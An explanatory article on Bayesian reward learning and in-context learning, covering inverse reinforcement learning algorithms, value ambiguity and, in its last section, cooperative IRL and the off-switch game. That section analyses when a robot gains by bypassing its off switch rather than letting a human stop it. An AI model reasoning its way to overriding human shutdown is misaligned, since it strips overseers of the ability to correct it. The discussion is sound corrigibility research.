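# Explicit and Implicit Bayesian Inference in Reward Learning and In-Context Learning

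## What does it mean to do Bayesian inference explicitly or implicitly?

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that assigns a probability to each hypothesis and updates it by a fixed rule after each new observation. Two branches of artificial intelligence research use it differently. Researchers in reward learning build systems that infer what someone wants from what that person does, and they often program the inference directly, with a list of possible goals, a probability for each, and code that updates the probabilities. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start with a network that contains no such list. The network is trained to predict the next word of a text, yet in controlled experiments networks of this type often make predictions close to those given by the Bayesian rule.

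The two cases are usually called explicit and implicit Bayesian inference. Someone who wants to check a program's estimate of its user's wishes can find a number to correct in an explicit program, but in a trained network it is not obvious that such a number exists, or where it would be.

### Rewards, beliefs and prompts

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number that represents how much somebody wants it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of two cars meeting where a slip road joins a motorway. A designer might assign +1 to an action that reduces the difference between their speeds and −1 to an action that increases it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. This problem has no unique answer because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One of them assigns zero to everything,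 and it fits since it makes every action equally good.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues for keeping a probability distribution over reward functions, rather than a single best guess, and treating the expert's actions as evidence. In its example of a world with four states, the expert's behavior makes sense if the expert values state 1, but also if the expert values state 2 or state 3.

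Bayes' rule combines a prior, the belief in a hypothesis before seeing the data, with a likelihood, the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. It multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the belief in each hypothesis after seeing the data. To predict the next observation, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. This average is called the posterior predictive.

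Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), uses attention to let each position draw on the earlier ones, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In-context learning is when a trained model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, illustrate it with GPT-3, an early large language model. When the prompt contains the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

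Their explanation begins with the training text. Suppose that a hidden variable lies behind each document, for instance "short biography", which makes a nationality likely after a name and an occupation likely after a nationality. A network that predicts such documents well has to pick up the hidden variable from the opening sentences, and it can do the same with a list of examples in a prompt. Xie and colleagues call the variable a concept; a more general name is the latent task. Written out, the model's prediction is

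p(output | prompt) = the average of p(output | task, prompt) over tasks, weighted by p(task | prompt),

which is the posterior predictive, with tasks as the hypotheses. Other explanations of in-context learning exist. The survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, sets the Bayesian one beside accounts in which the network fits a regression to the examples, or runs something like gradient descent on them as it reads.

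### A traveller and two trains

A traveller chooses between a cheap, slow train and a fast, expensive one. Either she values price or she values speed, and an observer gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. If she values price, the cheap train is worth 1 more to her than the fast one; if she values speed, it is the other way round. People make mistakes, so the observer adopts the Boltzmann choice model, which assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). A higher β means fewer mistakes. (Ramachandran and Amir give their expert's actions a likelihood of this form, with long-run reward in the place of value.) At β = 2, a traveller who values price takes the cheap train with probability

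e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881,

and a traveller who values speed takes it with probability 0.119.

She takes the cheap train. The posterior for "price" is

(0.5 × 0.881) / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881.

The posterior has the same value as the likelihood only because the prior was even; had the observer started at 0.2 for "price", the posterior would be 0.649. The probability that her next choice is also cheap is

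0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.790.

A few more histories show how the two numbers move.

| Choices so far | Posterior for "price" | Probability that the next choice is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| cheap | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| cheap, cheap | 0.982 | 0.867 |
| cheap, cheap, cheap | 0.998 | 0.879 |
| cheap, fast | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The forecast never exceeds 0.881, because even a traveller known for certain to value price takes the fast train about 12 times in 100. The posterior and the forecast are different quantities, and a system can produce the forecast even if no one has supplied the posterior.

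A short program can compute the forecast using a variable for the prior, a function for the likelihood and a variable for the posterior. After one cheap choice, the posterior variable holds 0.881, and the program uses it to compute a forecast of 0.790.

A neural network can also arrive at 0.790 by learning the frequencies of choices in its training data. Suppose we train it on the choices of 1,000 simulated travellers, 500 of each type, without labelling their types. About 500 of them take the cheap train first: 440 who value price and 60 who value speed. On the next trip, 388 of the 440 and 7 of the 60 take it again, which makes 395 out of 500, or 0.790. A network that has learned to match these frequencies will output 0.790 after one choice of the cheap train, even though its designers never built in the two types of traveller or the value 0.881.

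### Explicit inference, encoded posteriors and as-if behaviour

In *explicit Bayesian inference*, the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihood are separate objects that a person can read and change, and the system computes the posterior from them. The short program works this way. Changing only its prior for "price" from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers its forecast after one cheap choice from 0.790 to 0.613.

*Implicit Bayesian inference* is behaviour that approximates Bayesian prediction as a result of training, with no prior or posterior written into the system. The network meets this definition if its forecasts stay close to the right-hand column of the table. The definition doesn't specify how the network computes those forecasts, and there are at least two possibilities.

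The network might keep a running tally of cheap choices minus fast ones. In this example a forecaster needs only the tally, since the posterior for "price" is 1/(1 + exp(−2 × tally)), which gives 0.881 at a tally of 1. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that networks with a memory, when trained on many related tasks, come to track sufficient statistics in that memory, and so behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model without computing Bayes' rule step by step. A tally of this kind is an *encoded posterior*, a pattern in the network's activations from which one can read a posterior and on which the outputs depend. If the outputs do depend on the tally, resetting it from 1 to 0 should lower the forecast from 0.790 to 0.500 and shift the forecasts after later choices to match.

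The other possibility is a memorised table. There are only 2,047 histories of ten choices or fewer, so a system could store a separate forecast for each. Every forecast would be correct, but the entries would share nothing that an experimenter could reset. If the entry for "cheap" is changed to 0.500, the entry for "cheap, cheap" stays at 0.867. The table is *as-if Bayesian*, a term for any system whose outputs match a Bayesian's, however it produces them. The program and the tally-keeping network are as-if Bayesian too, but they also have an internal quantity that an experimenter could reset. Anyone who knows the two likelihoods can calculate the posterior, 0.881, from the table's forecast of 0.790, but the observer is then doing the calculation. Philosophers dispute whether this is enough for the table to "have" a posterior.

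A claim that a system behaves as if it were Bayesian must also specify the range of cases it covers. A traveller who certainly values price, but chooses with β = 1.325, takes the cheap train 79 times in 100. A program that models only this type of traveller always forecasts 0.790, which matches the Bayesian forecast after the traveller has taken the cheap train once but not after the second time. The same caution applies to real networks. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that capable transformers track Bayesian predictors within the families of functions they trained on, and that departures appear outside those families.

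Even agreement over a wide range may not determine the posterior, depending on which outputs one compares. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) construct a case with two unknown coefficients and a single data point, in which two different priors lead to posteriors with the same mean but different shapes. At a new query, the average predictions are identical, but one full predictive distribution has one peak and the other has two. A researcher who scored only average predictions, as several well-known experiments did, could not tell the posteriors apart. Earlier work on ordinary language has a further problem, noted in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), which is that no one knows the true posterior for natural text, so researchers have nothing exact to compare a model with. The traveller example avoids this problem because every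 number in it is known, and many researchers train small transformers on artificial data for the same reason.

The words "explicit" and "implicit" have a second meaning in this literature, which is easy to confuse with the one above. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino et al., 2024) calls a standard transformer the implicit model. The explicit model is also a trained network, but it has a bottleneck. One part compresses the examples into a short vector, and a second part must answer the query from that vector without access to the examples. "Explicit" here means that the model represents the task in that vector. Nobody writes down a prior or a likelihood for the model, and the vector need not express any uncertainty.

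Their result is still relevant to encoded posteriors. The researchers expected the bottleneck to help on unfamiliar inputs, such as queries drawn with three times the spread used in training, because it blocks shortcuts like answering from the nearest example. It gave no significant benefit. The vector often contained the true task variables, but the second part of the network used them poorly. When the researchers replaced that part with the true prediction function, performance on unfamiliar inputs rose markedly. So a network can contain a correct, readable variable and still produce outputs that don't depend on it in the right way.

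A mixed case, with a designed prior and learned inference, lies between the short program and the language model. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) write a prior as a program that generates artificial datasets, and train a transformer to predict held-out points in them. The trained network, called a prior-data fitted network, maps a new dataset directly to a prediction "without ever instantiating the posterior". This is called amortised inference because most of the computation is done once, in training, and each later dataset needs only a single pass through the network. The traveller network is also a mixed case. Someone chose the even split of types and the value of β, but those choices are in the simulator, so changing the prior to 0.2 means editing the simulator and training again. A language model has no simulator to edit, and the nearest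 thing it has to a prior is whatever mixture of tasks its training text contained.

The learned half of this arrangement is good but not exact. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) finds that these networks generally recover the intended posterior predictive very well. In situations that are rare under the prior, however, even larger models make errors, and separately trained networks disagree with one another. A traveller who takes ten cheap trains and then ten fast ones would be a rare case of this kind. The explicit program returns 0.500 for her, but the outputs of two networks trained on the same simulator might differ from that value and from each other.

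### What the distribution ranges over

A paper that calls a system Bayesian may be referring to any of three distributions, and the same figure can mean something different for each.

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the distribution is over reward functions. The 0.881 is the degree of belief that this traveller values price, and it changes as the traveller makes new choices.

In Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning, the distribution is over latent tasks, or "concepts", which are the possible sources of the text in the prompt. If the prompt is a record of the traveller's trips, this distribution nearly coincides with the one over reward hypotheses, because "someone who values price" is both a reward hypothesis and a hypothesis about what produced the record. This overlap is specific to the example, because a concept can also include a document's vocabulary, its format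 and the relation between its inputs and outputs, according to a post from the Stanford AI Lab. Most of that has no bearing on what anyone wants. A model could assign high probability to one task, such as sorting news stories by topic, even if the prompt contains no evidence about the user's preferences.

The remaining sense concerns a model's outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse a common way of fine-tuning language models, in which engineers train the model to raise a reward while they penalise it for drifting from its original distribution. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. With it, the optimum is

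new probability of a text = (original probability × exp(reward / β)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The equation has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In this formula β divides the reward, while in the Boltzmann model β multiplies the value, so a small β here acts like a large β there.

Suppose that a language model recommends the cheap train in half of its replies, and that the reward for recommending it is higher by 1. At β = 0.5 the formula gives a new probability of e²/(e² + 1), which is 0.881 again. But this 0.881 is the share of replies that recommend the cheap train. It doesn't measure anyone's uncertainty about what the traveller values, because the reward went into the calculation as a fixed number. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) fits this case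 and in-context learning into one mathematical template, and calls the exponentiated reward a "pseudo-likelihood". The prefix is accurate because exp(reward / β) is not the probability of any observation.

The two readings of 0.881 no longer agree after the traveller takes a fast train. Updating a posterior over her reward function lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.500. But the fine-tuned model still recommends the cheap train in 88 out of 100 replies, unless her latest trip is in its prompt and it takes the trip into account through in-context learning.

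## How does an agent with an explicit distribution over reward functions learn?

The observer in the earlier example could judge each choice by a single number because a train journey's benefits come on the same day, but many choices have benefits that come later. A traveller who buys a railcard spends money today and saves it on later journeys, and an observer who looked only at today's spending would conclude that she cares little about money. Ramachandran and Amir avoid this mistake by scoring each action by its long-run value. Their method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, has the same three parts as the two-train program (a prior, a likelihood and a posterior), but the likelihood takes far more computation.

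### From observed actions to a posterior

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The observer knows all of these but not the reward function, which in Ramachandran and Amir's version gives one number to each state.

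The link between rewards and behaviour is the optimal action value, Q*(s, a). This is the total discounted reward that a person can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise reward, rather than exploring, and that the person's way of choosing does not change over time. The observed actions then count as independent pieces of evidence, and the posterior is

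p(R | actions) ∝ p(R) × the product, over observed pairs (s, a), of exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s, and Q* is worked out for the reward function R. Each factor is the Boltzmann choice model, with Q* as the value.

Suppose a railcard costs 3 and saves 1 on every later journey, the traveller makes one journey a day, and γ = 0.9. The savings are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so for someone who values money at its face value, buying the card today is worth 9 − 3 = 6. Buying it tomorrow instead is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. At β = 2 she buys today with probability 0.769, whereas a traveller who is indifferent to money buys with probability 0.5. If the observer starts with even odds and sees her buy the card, the posterior for "values money" rises to 0.606. If the observer counted only today's reward, the posterior would fall to 0.005.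 Computing the correct posterior therefore requires planning, because the observer must work out what she would do tomorrow if she didn't buy today.

The choice of prior depends on the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows only the range of the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have rewards near zero. For tasks with a few goals, they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the range. For adventure games, they tried a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, since whether a door is locked doesn't matter once the player has the treasure. With this prior, their method recovered the rewards significantly better than with the uninformed priors.

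### Sampling the posterior

In the two-train example the program could list both hypotheses. With ten states and only ten possible rewards for each, there are already ten billion reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which takes a random walk through the space of reward functions:

1. Pick a random reward function from a grid, and solve the decision process to find its best policy (the rule that gives the best action in each state).
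2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random, which differs by one small step.
3. Work out the value of every action under the new rewards, assuming that the person goes on following the old policy.
4. If some action now beats the one in the old policy, that policy is out of date, so run the planner again, starting from the old policy.
5. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions. Move to the new one if it is more probable; otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
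6. Return to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited points serve as samples from the posterior. Step 5 uses only a ratio, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1.

The prior is over reward functions, but the likelihood depends on optimal action values, so computing it requires planning. Each candidate reward function has its own optimal values, and computing them requires solving the decision process for that candidate. PolicyWalk reduces the computation by planning again only when the old policy stops being optimal, but it still has to check the policy at every step, and the walk may need thousands of steps.

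In tests on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, which returns a single reward function. Policies based on the recovered rewards also lost less value. Ramachandran and Amir simulated two experts, a learner they stopped just short of the optimal policy and a planner that looked slightly too few steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so the method worked even though its likelihood was slightly wrong.

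### Avoiding the planning problem

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, run the calculation backwards. Going from rewards to optimal action values takes a planner, but going from the values back to the rewards takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (the expected value of the best action in the next state).

In the railcard example, a traveller who already has the card saves 1 a day, which is worth 10 in total. Buying the card has a value of 6, so the formula gives a reward of 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3 for buying it, because the card's price is 3. The ValueWalk algorithm proposes a set of action values and deduces the rewards from them. It then computes the prior from the rewards and the likelihood from the action values. These steps are differentiable, so the algorithm can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows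 the slope of the posterior and takes long steps that it seldom has to reject.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods' speed on square grids, where an agent walks from cell to cell. The table gives the seconds of computation per effective sample, meaning a sample that adds as much information as an independent one.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
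| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the smallest grid, the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ detectably in a statistical test, so the speedup did not reduce accuracy. On the largest grid, better sampling accounts for part of the gain and avoiding the planner accounts for the rest, as the middle row shows.

ValueWalk also works on problems with continuous states. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. They compared it with AVRIL, a faster method from 2021 that keeps a single best estimate of the action values. Both came close to the expert's performance when given 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer to do so. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

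*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with variational inference to reduce this computation. Its method, QVIRL, chooses a simple family of distributions and adjusts the parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. A neural network outputs a mean and a spread for each action value, along with a code used to calculate how strongly any two values are correlated. The formula above then turns the distribution over action values into one over rewards. The method needs some approximations, partly because the larger of two Gaussian quantities isn't itself Gaussian.

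A test on 100 random grids of 64 cells, with five short demonstrations each, measured how much accuracy QVIRL loses this way. ValueWalk's samples served as the reference posterior, meaning they were treated as correct. A 90% credible interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten. QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of cells, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk and only 52.1% for AVRIL, which was badly overconfident. QVIRL also learned two Atari games directly from the screen image. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn, a strong method without a posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. These differences are within the margin of error. Atari has no reference posterior, however, so the evidence that QVIRL's rewards are well calibrated comes from the small grids.

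Like the prior-data fitted network, QVIRL is a mixed case, but its prior and likelihood are formulas in the training objective instead of parts of a simulator.

### Acting on the posterior

Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent unsure what someone wants can average the possible reward functions by their posterior weight, then plan once to find the best policy for that average. It doesn't need to test every policy against every reward function. This works because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights depend on how often and how soon the policy reaches each state. Averaging these sums over the posterior gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of the average rewards.

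Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), object that the best policy for the posterior mean reward can contradict the demonstrations. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The true reward is 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the best policy is to try to move right in every state, as the demonstrations do. The observer has to estimate the first and last rewards, knowing that both lie between 0 and 1. In the first state, the best policy for the posterior mean chooses the action that returns to the start, which contradicts the demonstration. With a uniform prior, it makes the same mistake in the second state.

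The mean goes wrong because it includes reward functions that fit the demonstrations poorly. A true reward of 1 is at the top of the allowed range, so averaging it with other values must lower the estimate. Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which gives the correct policy in this example.

Choi and Kim's experiments on larger grids mostly favour the MAP estimate. In one setting with 36 unknown weights and a uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true weights (a distance of 3.27 against 4.45), yet its policy lost more value (1.38 against 0.13). In another setting, with 64 weights, the posterior mean did better, losing 0.35 against 1.63. These results are consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns the average loss when the prior and likelihood are correct and the sampling is accurate. Choi and Kim's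 likelihood allowed for mistakes, so an observer using it could reasonably overrule a demonstration, even though their simulated expert always took the best action. Ramachandran and Amir point out that the MAP estimate may be a poor summary of a posterior with several peaks.

Maximising the mean can also be the wrong aim if a bad outcome would be very harmful. Suppose an agent has seen a traveller make one cheap choice and must now book her a ticket. The cheap train is worth 1 to her if she values price and 0 if she values speed, the fast train is worth 0 and 1 respectively, and a mid-priced train is worth 0.6 either way. The expected value of the cheap train is 0.881, so an agent that maximises the mean books it. A cautious agent might instead maximise the average over the worst tenth of its posterior, called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The probability that she values speed is 0.119,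 which is enough to fill the worst tenth, so the cheap train scores 0 and the cautious agent books the mid-priced one. After a second cheap choice, that probability falls to 0.018, the cheap train scores 0.82, and both agents book it.

Bajgar and colleagues tested both rules on their 64-cell grids, with returns scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward. Under ValueWalk's posterior, the policy for the mean reward averaged 112.1 overall and 59.9 in its worst tenth. The cautious policy averaged 107.7 overall and 62.1 in its worst tenth, but this gain in the worst tenth was no larger than the margin of error. Under the true reward, the two policies scored almost the same, at 75.4 and 75.8.

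The policy that was best under the true reward scored poorly under the posterior, with an average of 64.0 and −4.1 in the worst tenth. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and this policy went through cells that could still be harmful under the posterior. An agent that guards against its own uncertainty will avoid such cells even when they are safe.

### Choosing what to ask

Another way to deal with uncertainty is to reduce it by asking. An agent can score a question by how much it expects the answer to reduce the entropy of its posterior, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Before any choices, the two-train observer is uncertain by exactly one bit. Offering the traveller the usual choice of trains is worth 0.473 bits on average. A choice with twice as much at stake is worth 0.870 bits, because the Boltzmann model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the options differ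 more. A choice between two identical trains is worth nothing. And after two cheap choices, asking the original question again is worth only 0.038 bits, so even a small cost for bothering her would be enough to make the agent stop. (Whether uncertainty also makes an agent accept correction from people depends on further assumptions.)

In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner often requests a demonstration from a particular starting state. Bajgar and colleagues had QVIRL choose starting states on the grids by the expected gain in information about the reward. With up to 30 requests, it did almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10. In the spacecraft task, QVIRL began with one full demonstration and could request short ones from any of 100 starting states. It clearly outperformed random requests, whether it chose them to gain information about the reward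 or to reduce the risk of a poor policy. AVRIL's failure to keep improving on the grids shows why the quality of the posterior matters, because an overconfident learner can't tell which demonstrations would teach it something.

### What more data cannot settle

Some uncertainty about the reward remains however many questions the agent asks, because the Boltzmann model depends on the reward only through the product β × Q*. Doubling every reward doubles every action value, so halving β as well leaves every choice probability unchanged. A traveller for whom the cheap train is worth 1 more than the alternative, with β = 2, takes it with probability 0.881, and so does a traveller for whom it is worth 2 more, with β = 1. If an observer gives these two hypotheses prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, observing a thousand journeys will not change them.

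Ramachandran and Amir avoid the question by treating β as known, which fixes the scale by assumption. This is often harmless for an agent serving one person, since doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. But the assumed scale matters if the agent has to weigh that person's reward against something on another scale, such as the time lost by asking her a question or the wishes of another passenger. If an agent adds up two travellers' rewards and treats one traveller as twice as error-prone, with rewards twice as large, it will give her double weight.

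The scale also affects Ramachandran and Amir's proof that PolicyWalk is efficient. The proof assumes that rewards shrink in proportion as the number of states grows, and they argue that this is harmless because one can scale the rewards up again afterwards. But with β fixed, smaller rewards make each action weaker evidence. Raising β to compensate makes the proof's bound on the number of steps grow exponentially.

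Other ambiguities show up in the posterior. On the nine-cell grid that Bajgar and colleagues used, the expert heads for a corner where the true reward is 10 and the episode ends. The posterior also allows a mildly negative reward in that corner if the rewards elsewhere are negative too, because the expert might be heading there to escape something worse. Demonstrations in other environments could settle this, for example in a grid where reaching the corner doesn't end the episode.

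### Values and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that observing someone in more environments may not remove. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. For example, a traveller who always chooses the cheap train may care about price and choose well, may care about speed but reliably choose the train she likes less, or may want nothing and take the cheap train out of habit.

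Any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so collecting more data doesn't help. The perverse traveller extends the scaling problem by reversing the signs of the rewards and β instead of doubling the rewards and halving β.

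Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't be relied on to separate what the person wants from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Given a program for the behaviour, a few extra lines produce a planner that ignores rewards and a reward of zero everywhere. A few different lines produce a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Both explanations are almost as short as the program for the behaviour. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and its reward function also adds only a few lines, and the reversed pair produces the same behaviour.

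They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people value or how rational they are, which can't come from observation alone. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning already contains one. A positive β in the likelihood means that people tend to choose what is better for them, which rules out the perverse traveller before any data arrive. The designer has to supply this assumption, and in an explicit system anyone can see and replace it.

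The argument about simplicity is less secure than the basic result. It depends on the sensible explanation of human behaviour being longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation must include many details about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. But a program that merely reproduces the behaviour has to reproduce those effects too. If the shortest way to do so is to simulate a person with goals and biases, the sensible explanation could be the shortest.

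In physics, one could similarly "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists everything that happened, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. Correct predictions are enough for many purposes in physics, but not for helping a person do better than she would alone. All of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but to help her, an agent must also know which parts of that behaviour reflect her goals and which are mistakes.

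The sign reversal is also harder to dismiss than the other cases. A standard simplicity prior makes the reversed explanation about 1,000 times less probable if its program is 10 bits longer, but the difference in length, and even which program is shorter, can depend on the programming language.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) look for assumptions weak enough to be plausible and strong enough to work. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes her mistakes are random can't tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a person who consistently does the opposite of what she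 wants also satisfies it. They then add one of two assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what she wants in some of the tasks and can learn her biases from those.

Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated people who moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence, or giving in to a small reward on the way to a large one. A neural network learned the planner from the data. Learning the bias led to better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of people did better overall. They expected the approach to improve as neural planners improved on those available in 2019.

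A person's errors can help an observer infer her rewards if the observer has the right model of those errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so her choice reveals nothing about them. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

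Armstrong and Mindermann also consider examining how a person decides, as well as what she does. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls against Bob, who is betting confidently. She might want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she might want to please him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables.

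## Does explicit uncertainty about the reward make an agent defer to people?

An agent that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to ask her. It may also have a reason to let her stop it, because her decision to stop it is evidence about what she wants. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others at the University of California, Berkeley, built a safety proposal on this idea. An agent with a fixed goal usually does better by staying switched on, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. The Berkeley group asked whether an agent with a posterior over goals would behave differently.

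### A shared reward that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The robot has a prior over possible reward functions and updates it as the human acts. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

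The game gives the human a reason to teach. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two paperclips, the robot will infer that she prefers them and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one of each, and the robot infers that she has only a weak preference, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She therefore gains by giving up 0.04 at first to signal her weak preference, and making one of each is the better choice for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. The right likelihood thus depends on whether a person is teaching or simply working, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning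 assumes that the person is simply working.

This game is easier to solve than most games with private information, which are usually very hard, because the human's only private information is θ. The robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same fact to cut the computation by an exponential factor and to allow for humans who make mistakes. This let them solve larger games, in which the human still chose actions to teach the robot and the robot still interpreted them as teaching.

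### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this framework to a single decision. A robot considering an action has three options. It can go ahead and bypass the off switch, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose that the action is worth +1 to her with probability p and −1 otherwise. Going ahead is worth

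p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

If the robot waits, and she makes the wrong decision with probability e, a good action goes through with probability p(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)e. Waiting is worth

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

So waiting is at least as good as going ahead when e ≤ 1 − p, and at least as good as switching off when e ≤ p. For an action that is probably good, the first condition is stricter. At p = 0.9, the robot defers to someone who errs at most one time in ten.

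Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. If she says "stop", the posterior probability that the action is good becomes pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)), which is at most one half exactly when e ≤ 1 − p. The robot defers if her "stop" would change its best guess about whether the action is good. A switch tripped at random, for example by lightning, carries no information about the action. In that case e is 0.5, and when the action is probably good, waiting is worth only half as much as acting.

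Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version. If the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The proof follows a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. A robot that is certain of the action's value, by contrast, defers only to someone who never errs. For a human who sometimes errs and a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

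σ² × (how steeply her approval rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and her competence, and the second is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. The second term is larger in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so nobody would want the car to let the toddler switch it off.

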